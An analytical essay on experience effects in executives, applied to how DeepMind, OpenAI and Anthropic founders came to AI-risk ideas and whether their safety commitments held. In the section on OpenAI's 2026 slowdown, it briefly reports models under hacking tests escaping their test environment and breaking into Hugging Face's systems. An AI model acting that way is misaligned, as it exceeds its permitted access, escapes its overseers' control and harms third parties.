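Studies of a specific experience, such as military service, have a weakness that manager fixed effects lack. CEOs who share the experience may also share a birth year, a region or a type of first employer. Averaging over more CEOs does not remove the influence of these shared traits, or of matching between CEOs and firms. If cautious boards prefer a certain kind of candidate, a larger sample only makes the estimate of that preference more precise. Benmelech and Frydman faced this problem with veterans, who may have joined firms that were already conservative.

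### Many experiences and many outcomes

Researchers also choose which experience to study. Rau and colleagues list ten in an appendix comparing their results with earlier work: prenatal pollution, the Depression, military service, a first job in a recession, natural disasters, the birth of a daughter, the diversity of the home community, the family's social class, birth order and religious schooling. In one of these studies, replacing a firstborn CEO with a later-born one was associated with slightly lower volatility. In another, having a daughter was associated with about 3% higher overheads.

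The pollution study alone tests 24 outcomes. If an experience had no effect on any of them, and the outcomes were unrelated, there would still be a 71% chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% threshold. Ten such experiences with 24 outcomes each make 240 tests, of which about 12 would pass by chance. If researchers published only those results, readers would see a dozen apparent effects of childhood on corporate policy and wouldn't know about the other 228 tests.

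Selective reporting of this simple kind cannot explain the pollution study's results, because 18 of its 24 outcomes are significant at the 5% level, when chance alone should produce about one. But the outcomes overlap heavily, as they do in the disaster studies, so a single chance or biased difference in debt could account for several of the 18. After a strict correction for 24 tests, only five results would remain significant: kink, default risk, the cost of bonds, return on assets and forced departures. Leverage would narrowly miss. That correction is too strict for overlapping outcomes, so the right count is somewhere between five and 18.

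For each test, researchers also have to decide at what ages an experience counts, how severe it must be, which CEOs to leave out and what to control for, and a reader may never see these choices. In the disaster studies, such choices changed the share of CEOs counted as exposed from 12% to 67%. A researcher acting in good faith can try several versions and keep the one that seems most sensible, which will often be the one that supported the hypothesis.

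In a 2023 draft, Ieong and colleagues reported that firms run by CEOs exposed to pollution had higher interest costs, more firm-specific volatility and a greater chance of a credit rating below investment grade. None of these three results is significant in the 2025 version. The researchers first argued that pollution had impaired the CEOs' ability to judge risk. By 2025 they had found that exposed CEOs ran some internal operations more efficiently than other CEOs did, so they rejected simple impairment and proposed optimism and promotion contests as explanations instead. Revising a theory to fit new results is normal, but those results cannot then be used to test the revised theory.

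For the same reason, agreement between published studies is weaker support than it seems. Rau and colleagues note that their estimate of 3.1 points of extra leverage is close to the 3.3 points that Bernile and his co-authors found for moderate disasters. In the pollution study, an estimate smaller than about 2.1 points would not have been statistically significant. If the true effect were 1 point, most estimates would not be significant, and the few that were would all be at least twice the true size. Published estimates could therefore agree with one another and all be too high.

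A researcher can guard against this by writing down the experience, the outcome and the expected direction before looking at any accounts. New data would also help, but new American CEOs arrive slowly, so samples from other countries may be a quicker source.

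## How AI company leaders came to AI-risk ideas, and what they built

Studies of floods, wars and recessions can average over hundreds of executives, but DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the leading AI companies, have too few founders for that. Still, enough is on record to work out roughly when each founder encountered the idea that AI could be catastrophic, what they were doing at the time, and what they did next.

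Most of these leaders had some contact with the early AI-risk communities. Those communities included LessWrong, an online forum; the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit of the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky; and parts of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their time and money.

### Books, housemates and conferences

The table gives each leader's earliest recorded contact with AI-risk ideas, though any of them may have heard these ideas sooner. It includes Mark Zuckerberg of Meta (formerly Facebook) for comparison.

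| | Earliest known contact | Age | Occupation at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, DeepMind | A book by Ray Kurzweil, around 2000 | Mid to late 20s | Software engineer |
| Demis Hassabis, DeepMind | Meeting Legg, 2009 | 32 or 33 | University researcher |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Effective giving, 2007 or 2008; AI risk, by 2014 | About 25; about 31 | Physics student; biology researcher |
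| Sam Altman, OpenAI | A book by Nick Bostrom, by early 2015 | 29 | Head of a start-up investor |
| Elon Musk, OpenAI | A conversation with Hassabis, 2012 | 40 or 41 | Head of Tesla and SpaceX |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | None known | | |

Legg has the longest history with these ideas. According to a 2023 profile in TIME, he read Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and decided that there was a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028, a forecast he has never changed. He took it seriously enough to return to university, starting a doctorate in Lugano in 2003. USI's *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008) summarises his thesis, which explored a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. He met Hassabis at University College London in 2009, and the two founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman a year later.

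Kurzweil's book is largely hopeful, so Legg seems to have read its forecast before he came across warnings about AI. But he was worried before DeepMind existed. *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026), a critical history of AI safety research by a former employee of DeepMind and OpenAI, describes Legg as an early member of LessWrong who gave talks about the danger. In a 2011 interview on the forum, Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century". He put the chance of human extinction within a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and said that nobody had a good estimate.

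Hassabis had less to do with these circles. According to JPT's *DeepMind and Google*, he spoke at the Singularity Institute's annual conference in San Francisco in August 2010 about ways of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically any mental task a person can. But Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, portrays him as someone who never belonged to that crowd and who thinks of himself as a scientist who wants to understand reality.

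Dario Amodei came to AI-risk ideas through charity. His sister Daniela, now Anthropic's president, has recalled that he was an early fan of GiveWell, which recommends charities based on evidence. GiveWell then dealt mainly with global poverty, so his interest in it in 2007 did not itself expose him to ideas about AI risk, but it led to them through its co-founder, Holden Karnofsky. Mathews and Goldman (2025), in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband*, report that Karnofsky and Dario were roommates and that Karnofsky later married Daniela. By 2014 Dario was discussing AI with Yudkowsky. He left biology for AI research that same year, so it's hard to say whether his worry about AI led him into the field or resulted from working in it.

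Altman's contact with AI-risk ideas was brief by comparison. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, a blog post from February 2015, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more likely, but less likely to kill everyone. He recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published the year before. He had seen a small version of the problem as a student in Stanford's AI lab, where he learned that programs often achieve their goals in ways nobody predicted. OpenAI launched ten months after the post.

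Hassabis told Musk about the danger of AI when they met at SpaceX in 2012, and Musk later invested in DeepMind. In August 2014 Musk recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter, adding that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". He then gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on the risks. By comparison, GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) and Bostrom's institute at Oxford at about $1 million each.

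Zuckerberg has no comparable history. According to Mallaby, Facebook offered more money for DeepMind than Google did, but Hassabis turned it down because Zuckerberg didn't see AI as more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. Meta went on to build large AI models. A company evidently doesn't need a founder who worries about AI risk to enter the field, and any effect of a founder's early concern has to show up in how the company behaves after entering.

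### How this differs from a flood or a draft

The AI founders sought out the ideas that worried them, whereas children caught in a flood and men who were drafted did not choose those experiences. Many people read Kurzweil around 2000, but hardly any of them gave up a job to take a doctorate in machine intelligence. Legg did, and whatever led him to do so was presumably there before he read the book. He resembles a volunteer soldier, whose attitude to risk may explain both why he enlisted and how he later ran a company.

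Researchers could address this problem with an instrument, meaning a chance event that exposed only some future AI founders to these arguments. Random roommate assignment at a university might provide one. Amodei's housemates would not work as an instrument because they were friends with similar interests.

All of these people were also adults when they came to these ideas. The disaster studies cover ages 5 to 15, and only Legg was near the 18-to-25 range in which attitudes form, according to the impressionable-years hypothesis. This age difference is a less serious objection to the comparison because bankers who lived through a crisis in mid-career still seemed to act on it twenty years later.

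Another difference is that the exposure never stopped. Karnofsky is Amodei's brother-in-law and used to live with him. He ran Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, when it gave OpenAI $30 million over three years. Amodei was working at OpenAI at the time. The grant put Karnofsky on OpenAI's board, where he and one other director would oversee safety and governance (Open Philanthropy, 2017). He left the board in 2021 and joined Amodei's company, Anthropic, in January 2025 to work on its safety policy.

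Funders also brought AI-risk ideas to the companies. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, was an early investor in Anthropic. In Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), an edited transcript of a phone call, he says that the Singularity Institute was the first group to bring the problem of safe AI to his attention. Companies can also choose staff who share the concern. Legg told TIME that he used to bring up AGI and its risks in job interviews to see how candidates reacted, since many people found it "completely bonkers".

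The running average that Malmendier and Nagel fitted to households can roughly illustrate how much continued contact matters, although they designed it for market returns. With a λ of 1.5, a single year's experience at 31 would make up less than 4% of the total for Amodei, who is now about 43, while everything since then would make up a little over half. Even a theory in which the effects of experience fade would therefore predict that he is still worried, so any worry he has now tells us very little about whether the first encounter left a permanent mark.

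These leaders also encountered AI risk mostly as an argument, and a belief based on argument ought to be easier to revise than a memory of fear. Legg may be an example. In 2023 he gave a 70% chance that he and others would solve the problem of controlling powerful AI by 2028. He told TIME that later work had dealt with many of the difficulties early researchers foresaw, such as getting AI to understand human values, and that many pessimists had failed to take this into account. He may have been updating his beliefs, as he should, or he may have been optimistic because he leads the team responsible for the solution.

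Matching is less of a problem here than in the corporate studies, because Legg and Amodei founded their companies and were not picked by a board to carry out its plan. But founders have to share power. Ngo, who joined DeepMind in 2018, remembers that Hassabis had almost all the executive authority by then, while Legg, the founder with the strongest ties to AI-risk circles, seemed somewhat sidelined.

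The worst problem is that the comparison leaves out people who heard the same arguments and decided to have nothing to do with building AI, since they do not run AI companies. Jan Kulveit, who works with an alignment research group in Prague, gives an example in the comments under Ngo's post. In early 2023 his group discussed several ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to write out their thoughts, but it published none of them and worked on other things. He complains that nobody gets credit for this kind of restraint. The most cautious responses also leave almost no evidence for anyone studying how early concern affects people.

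### Founding a company because of the danger

DeepMind's mission was to build AGI and then use it to solve humanity's other problems. In the 2011 interview, Legg said he thought safety couldn't simply come first, because researchers did not agree on what intelligence was or how a human-level AI would work, and so could hardly make one safe. Abstract analysis without a real understanding of AGI, he said, would be "very shaky". On this view, building AGI is part of learning how to control it. Mallaby adds that Hassabis hoped to gather the best scientists in one place, as the Manhattan Project had, so that a single careful team would build AGI without a race.

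OpenAI's founders objected to concentrated control of AI. Elektor's *OpenAI* quotes Altman as wanting AI to be freely available to everyone instead of belonging to "a single entity that is a million times more powerful than any human". Rivalry with DeepMind also played a part. Musk had tried to buy DeepMind in 2014 and lost to Google, and Mallaby reports that he later attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board, listened to its plans, and then helped to start a competitor. Hagey's *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* traces OpenAI partly to conversations between Altman and Peter Thiel about DeepMind's progress. Thiel had invested in DeepMind, and his early interest in AI owed a good deal to Yudkowsky.

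Some people in the same circles thought the plan was dangerous from the start. In *Should AI Be Open?*, available from the Future of Life Institute, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a world in which nuclear weapons turn out to be easy to make. Its leaders want to prevent any country from having a monopoly, so they send instructions to every household, and within a week both hemispheres are in ruins. Sharing AI would likewise make things worse if the danger lies more in the technology itself than in who owns it.

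Open Philanthropy nevertheless made its grant to OpenAI fifteen months later, to gain influence over safety there. Good Ventures, the foundation that worked alongside Open Philanthropy, noted that most of OpenAI's work at the time was on advancing the state of the art in AI.

The Amodeis and several colleagues left OpenAI in late 2020 and founded Anthropic, which builds the same kind of models. Mathews and Goldman report that the group left partly because they thought OpenAI was becoming too focused on commercial products at the expense of safety research.

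Concern about AI did affect what these people did. The founders of OpenAI did not trust Google with the technology, and the founders of Anthropic did not trust OpenAI with it, so each group added another company to the race. Legg anticipated something like this in 2011, when he said that greater awareness of the risks could be "a double edged sword" because large companies and governments might secretly panic and start an arms race.

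The three companies are also not independent cases. Thiel connects DeepMind to OpenAI, and Karnofsky and the Amodeis connect OpenAI to Anthropic. In a field this small, the three together may provide little more evidence than one company would about what early concern about AI risk leads to.

### The charge of acceleration

Ngo complains that people who said they wanted to make AI safe did much of the work that made it powerful. At OpenAI, Amodei pushed to scale up the company's language models, from GPT-1 to GPT-2 and then GPT-3, partly on the grounds that safety research needed stronger models to study. Other researchers with safety motives developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers it towards the ones they like. OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of a model more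 than 100 times its size. The researcher Beth Barnes has pointed out that this comparison probably makes the small model look better than it is, because it was trained to please the raters. ChatGPT drew on this work and on a browsing model that some of its developers had defended as a way to make AI more honest.

According to Ngo, the same thing happened at DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher, moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, where he helped start the company's first large language model in 2020. Anthropic's first paper presented a general-purpose assistant as a way to study alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people intend. Ngo replies that Anthropic had to invent the assistant before it had anything to align.

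The leaders justified all this largely with two arguments. One was about "overhang", the surplus of computing power that builds up because chips improve every year whether or not anyone trains large models on them. According to this argument, if developers hold back, whoever finally goes ahead will be able to scale up at once, leaving the world no time to adjust, so it is safer to make progress early and gradually. Ngo says Altman made this argument to him in 2022 or 2023, then turned out to be planning to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would have added to the surplus he had warned about. Ngo concluded that Altman had been lying about his motives. Altman might also have changed his mind, but I know of no public explanation from him that would settle it.

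The other argument was that someone else would build advanced AI anyway. Ngo points out that safety-minded researchers were deeply involved in all three ChatGPT-like systems that existed in 2022. To a large extent, each group feared other groups that were making the same argument.

Other critics of Anthropic's founders put more weight on the time lost. They argue that no other company was ready to train models on text at that scale, and that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. One commenter under Ngo's post, who thinks the critics make too much of this, puts the acceleration at two to four years at most. These guesses are close, though neither side can measure the acceleration, and they disagree mainly about whether a few years matter.

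Ngo is confident that people who tend to produce the opposite of what they say they want, which he calls "pessimization", should not have great power, and he includes his own time at OpenAI in the criticism. He is not confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world. His evidence about motives is weaker than his evidence about events. He says that little distinguishes the work on human feedback from what somebody who only wanted more capable AI would have done. A sincere safety researcher might also have done that work, so the work alone can't show the motive behind it.

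Ngo originally criticised Amodei for not holding back a paper on scaling laws, which showed how predictably language models improve with more data and computing power. He withdrew the claim after readers produced evidence that the paper had stayed unpublished for about six months.

### The case for working at the frontier

Amodei explained his reasoning to the journalist Karen Hao, whose book *Empire of AI* Ngo quotes. He said nobody knows what AGI will look like or when it will arrive, so OpenAI looked for systems that posed at least some of the same difficulties. Handling those well would better prepare it for "the bigger leagues". Legg said something similar in 2011, and this is a reasonable way to learn about most technologies. Hao objects that this reasoning takes the arrival of AGI for granted, when OpenAI was doing as much as anyone to bring it about.

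Sam Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic working on how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, wrote the most detailed reply to Ngo. He says he would have made many of the same choices as the researchers Ngo criticises, and that he ought to change course if those choices made things worse. But he doesn't think Ngo has shown that they did. He argues that any real progress on alignment will make AI more useful and therefore speed up investment, so the fact that it did so proves little. He also argues that the present could be worse, because today's models do far less damage than they could and mostly write out their reasoning in ordinary language that people can monitor. He thinks safety research deserves some of the credit for this.

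Ngo agrees that several things have gone better than expected but attributes most of that to luck. He also doubts that anyone can reliably work out what would have happened otherwise. Researchers who studied CEOs had the same problem but could at least compare firms whose leaders had died suddenly, while there is no second AI industry to compare with this one.

Another commenter defends the founders more bluntly, arguing that the people who build AI will decide how much care to take, so it is better if they are frightened of it. If everyone who feels the fear resigns, only those who don't will be left. The commenter adds that without the founders, Google, Facebook and university researchers would have carried on somewhat more slowly, and the people warning about the danger would have been outsiders with no claim on politicians' attention. The weak point of this argument is its assumption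 that frightened people stay frightened after years of money and status. Kulveit thinks they usually don't. In his view, people's beliefs shift until the well-paid job looks harmless or even helpful, so few tell themselves that they are risking everyone's lives for a salary.

One of the overhang argument's defenders says that Ngo has misread it. By this account, everyone agreed that working on AI sooner would bring dangerous AI sooner. They hoped that the last stretch, from nearly dangerous to very dangerous, would then take longer because there would be fewer chips to run AI on. The extra months might be more useful than earlier ones, since researchers would have nearly dangerous systems to study and governments would have a reason to act. This position is coherent, but it depends on timing. If investment in chips is soaring just as AI reaches that stretch, starting early will have slowed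 it very little.

### High stakes and dislike of risk

A person can believe the stakes are high without being averse to taking risks. This makes it less odd that someone would call a technology the greatest threat to humanity and then start a company to build it.

Suppose the companies already developing powerful AI will cause a catastrophe with a probability of 20%. A worried researcher could start a more careful company, with a one-in-three chance of getting there first and a 10% risk if it does. The overall risk would fall:

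⅓ × 10% + ⅔ × 20% = 16.7%

But a new competitor may make every company hurry. If that adds 5 percentage points to each company's risk, the total becomes 21.7%, and the researcher has made things worse. The new company helps only if hurrying adds less than about 3.3 points.

The researcher's dread of the catastrophe doesn't affect this calculation, because the same catastrophe is possible whether or not they start a company. A timid person and a bold one who agreed on the numbers would make the same choice. Founding an AI company is therefore poor evidence of either caution or a lack of worry. The choice depends on an estimate of how much rivals will react, and a would-be founder has a strong incentive to estimate low.

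Aversion to risk matters more when the choice is between going ahead and waiting. Delay might make AI safer, but it also postpones the benefits, and people who agree about the danger can disagree about whether that tradeoff is worthwhile. Altman seemed fairly relaxed about it in June 2015. Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’*, reports him telling a conference that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime. In the same interview, he said that if he were President Obama he might commit $100 billion to safety research. His remark about the end of the world sounds like a joke, but people don't usually talk that way about something they are determined to avoid.

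Hope may be part of the explanation. One reader of Ngo's post argues that many people in AI safety have always been more excited by AI than repelled by it. LessWrong grew out of a movement that looked forward to superintelligent machines curing death, and its members kept that hope after they learned about the danger. Legg told TIME that an extremely capable and ethical AI could make the world "a much, much better place". Living through a flood as a child offers no similar hope, which is one more reason not to expect it to have the same effect as learning about AI risk.

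Tallinn and Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, had similar fears about AI but made different choices when they had the chance to invest in Anthropic. Tallinn invested, reasoning that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money elsewhere. His policy is to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on making it safe, though he concedes that the criticism of this is fair. Dai declined because he did not want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans or become biased in its favour.

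## Whether early concern has lasted in AI companies' safety priorities

A founder who starts an AI company out of worry may worry less once the company has investors, customers and rivals. One sign of whether the concern has lasted is what the company sacrifices for safety, such as by committing staff and computing power, accepting delays or binding itself to commitments. Essays and interviews are weaker evidence because they require a company to give up little. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have all sought or made safety commitments that require real sacrifices, and enough time has passed to see what became of those commitments.

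### What each account predicts

If early contact with AI-risk communities had a lasting effect on a leader, that leader should keep funding safety at about the same rate even as competition grows. If leaders instead learn from a running average of their experiences, their priorities should gradually shift to reflect their recent experience.

Two other explanations give the leader's past a much smaller role. A company may be careful because it has hired careful people. If so, its priorities should change as its staff changes. Or it may respond to courts, customers, investors and rivals, in which case companies should change course at about the same time even if their leaders have very different histories.

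| What drives safety priorities | As competition grows | After a serious accident | When the leader changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imprint on the leader | Hold steady | Change little | Change with the leader |
| Leader's running average | Drift towards recent lessons | Tighten, then slowly relax | Change if the successor's experience differs |
| Staff selection | Hold until the staff change | Change if the staff insist | Change little at first |
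| Outside pressure | Follow rivals, investors and governments | Tighten at several companies at once | Change little |

These predictions are less distinct than they appear in the table, because a leader with a constant fear of catastrophe could still change policy. Such a leader might promise to stop if AI became dangerous, then drop the promise after deciding that a less careful rival would take the lead. The company's behaviour would then look like drift, even though the imprint on the leader's goals had lasted.

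The running average does not give a clear direction either. It weights Dario Amodei's years at Anthropic heavily, but he could have learned from them that a company can sell powerful AI without a catastrophe, or that AI is becoming dangerous faster than he expected.

### DeepMind and Project Mario

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders got Google to promise a board to oversee ethics and safety. The board's 2015 meeting, which Musk attended, did not lead to a lasting check on Google. The founders began to press for stronger independent oversight, an effort known as Project Mario that went on for years. They wanted a separate legal structure, partly because they thought no single corporation should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build.

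The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had called off the talks. Two years later, under pressure from ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group and put Hassabis in charge of the combined group.

DeepMind's founders spent six years negotiating for a board that could overrule them, which is fairly good evidence that their concern survived the sale. But founders often want independence from a parent company for ordinary reasons, such as control over budgets and research. The evidence on the DeepMind founders' motives also comes largely from the people involved. Mallaby spent more than thirty hours talking to Hassabis for his history of the company, though he also drew on critics such as Suleyman, a co-founder now estranged from Hassabis.

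Google had the final say regardless of how DeepMind's founders felt, much as a board can overrule a CEO who dislikes debt. The founders' failure to win independence therefore doesn't show that they had stopped caring about safety, nor does their persistence show that Google devoted more to safety because of them.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, and Jan Leike, a safety researcher who had come from DeepMind, led the team.

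Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team ten months into its planned four years. Leike said publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, but Fortune reported that it never supplied this share and repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power.

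Even if a company kept this promise, the share of its computing power given to safety would shrink as its total grew. If it had 100 units in 2023 and 1,000 by 2027, the promised 20 units would fall from 20% of the total to 2%.

If Altman's early concern about AI left an imprint on him, OpenAI's conduct is evidence that it did not last. He called superhuman AI a grave threat in 2015, and in 2023 his company made a large safety commitment that it did not keep. A defender of imprinting could reply that reading a book at 29 is too slight an experience to have a permanent effect. That may be right, but it is an explanation offered after the result was known.

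OpenAI slowed down in 2026 after models it was testing for hacking skills escaped their test environment in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold.

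Altman described the break-in as "the first security incident that I have felt very viscerally", according to Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming*. This is close to what Malmendier's work on experience would predict. Altman had known the arguments for at least eleven years but seems to have reacted more strongly to an accident involving his own company's models.

The pause had another trigger besides the accident. On 7 August, OpenAI got strong results from an unreleased model called Astra and could not rule out that it had reached the "critical" level of cyber risk in the company's safety framework. A written rule may therefore have contributed to the pause, regardless of Altman's feelings.

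Outside pressure also changed the board of OpenAI's controlling foundation. In October 2025, OpenAI signed a restructuring agreement with California's attorney general that required the foundation to add a director who did not also sit on the for-profit company's board. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the company's first year under the agreement, the foundation met this condition about six weeks before the deadline by appointing Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI. *What just happened?* dates his activity on LessWrong to 2010.

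If OpenAI becomes more careful, Christiano's early exposure to AI-risk ideas may not be the reason. A state official had demanded that his seat be created, and the foundation filled it during an uproar over safety. His power to change the company may also be limited, because only two of the 11 directors serve on the foundation's board alone.

### Anthropic's promise to stop

Anthropic tried to bind itself in advance with its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, which defined levels of danger and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic committed to pausing training if a model's abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle, and to resuming only once the safeguards were adequate.

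The company has loosened the policy several times since. In May 2025, shortly before it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, it dropped attacks by sophisticated insiders from the security standard that those safeguards had to meet. In February 2026 it went much further and gave up its commitment to stop even if competitors did not. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told TIME that a unilateral promise made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

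Anthropic replaced the old commitment with a promise to publish regular reports on the risks of its models and a list of safety goals. It still promised to delay development under certain conditions, including that its leaders believed both that the company was ahead of its rivals and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Because those leaders decide whether the conditions are met, this promise binds them much less than the original rule did.

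Anthropic weakened its commitments as they became harder to keep, which looks like drift under commercial pressure. But Karnofsky, whose ties to AI-risk circles are among the longest at the company, worked on the 2026 revision and defended it publicly. He argued for a more flexible policy while presenting himself as someone who still takes the danger seriously. If he is sincere, his worry has lasted but no longer leads him to support the same rule. Outsiders who relied on the promise to stop lose the same assurance whether or not he is sincere.

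Changes in the workforce could also explain the drift. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that most early employees came from the AI-safety community and that the company now has more than 5,000 people. Former employees told her that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. For example, if 80% of the first 200 employees came from AI-safety circles and 10% of the next 4,800 did, the share from those circles would fall to about 13% even if nobody changed their mind.

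Resignations may have the same effect. The researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 over safety concerns and spoke at a protest outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". An Anthropic spokesperson said the company remained committed to building AI carefully and getting companies to compete on safety.

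Amodei's own account of selection is more hopeful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that many recruits joined his company because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was why. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice, and calls this a "Race to the Top". If it works as he describes, his early concern could, through the job market, affect safety at other companies, including those whose leaders never shared it.

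### A six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision.

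Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that make models more capable to alignment and related work. That is about 2% of a workforce of 5,000, though presumably a larger share of the teams they left. Amodei said he could extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

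In a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues while the training run is delayed. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

Anthropic's second commitment, which may matter more, is to experiment with a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for research into making later models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei also proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, separately ran the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how a 60-day wait would affect the arrival of superintelligence,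 meaning AI far beyond human ability.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated postponement |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
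| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |

The superintelligence figures come from Gould and Bostock, and the rest come from Lifland. All the figures depend on the same model of how AI will speed up its own development, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland also assumes that a company keeps the waiting period throughout that acceleration, but Anthropic has so far adopted its 14-day wait only as an experiment.

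A delay can set a company back a lot without slowing AI much. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead could lose half of it by delaying six weeks, even if the world reached dangerous AI only three days later. The lost lead is a better measure of how much Anthropic will give up for safety than the three days, which matter more for judging whether the sacrifice does any good.

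Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on news of the delay, which suggests that investors did not think the company had given up much. Perhaps they thought that a reputation for safety would attract customers or that the delay would reduce the chance of an expensive accident. If so, a founder with no interest in AI risk might have made the same choice.

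One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic sacrificed anything, since it might just have finished pretraining one set of models and planned to use its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replies that employees would probably expose such a deception. A third points to the transfer of researchers as a real sacrifice. To settle the matter, an outsider would need records of how Anthropic used its computing power before and during the delay, as well as the schedule it had planned.

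The timing of Anthropic's delay fits a response to recent events at least as well as it fits a steady imprint of early concern. In August, when OpenAI paused, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, but by the end of November it had done so. Between those dates, Amodei published a first essay calling for slower development, and more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement asking for the tools to pace it. Anthropic also became a public company less than two weeks before Amodei announced the delay.

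Amodei could answer that he has been consistent and that the danger has grown. He writes that AI development has reached its "most treacherous stretch", and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. A leader with a permanent fear of catastrophe might well build quickly while models were weak and slow down as they became dangerous. But a leader who first became seriously worried in 2026 would behave the same way.

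Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the AI companies closely, finds the record mixed. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he credits Anthropic with taking bold stands at substantial cost and with a relatively strong safety culture, which he still considers inadequate. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he adds that circumstances sometimes force the company into the right or wrong choice in ways that are hard to see. Such choices are weak evidence of its priorities.

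### What the companies disclose

Anthropic has published one of the few figures on how an AI company divides its computing power. It estimated that safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). Research carried out mainly by AI used about 12%.

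This 6% can't be compared directly with OpenAI's pledge of 20%, or with the 20% that OpenAI now says monitoring adds to the cost of its riskiest work, because the three figures are percentages of different things. For example, a company might have 100 units of computing power, of which 50 go to research and 30 to risky work that needs monitoring.

| Percentage | Base | Units |
|---|---|---|
| 6% for safety work | Research and development | 3 |
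| 20% promised to alignment | All computing power secured by the date of the pledge | 20, if it had 100 units then |
| 20% added by monitoring | The work being monitored | 6 |

Monitoring also serves a different purpose from alignment research, so a company could spend heavily on monitoring its models and almost nothing on learning how to make them safe.

One week in July may not be typical, and Anthropic decided for itself what counted as safety work. That choice matters because the same experiment can be both safety and capabilities research. For example, teaching a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell. *What just happened?* argues for this reason that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research has lost most of its meaning. Counting safety staff would raise the same problem, and the companies don't publish counts based on a shared definition.

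Anthropic set out its methods so that other companies could report the same measurements, according to *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026). In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic also says it plans to have outside evaluators monitor key metrics of this kind. Until rivals publish comparable figures, nobody can tell whether 6% is high or low for the industry.

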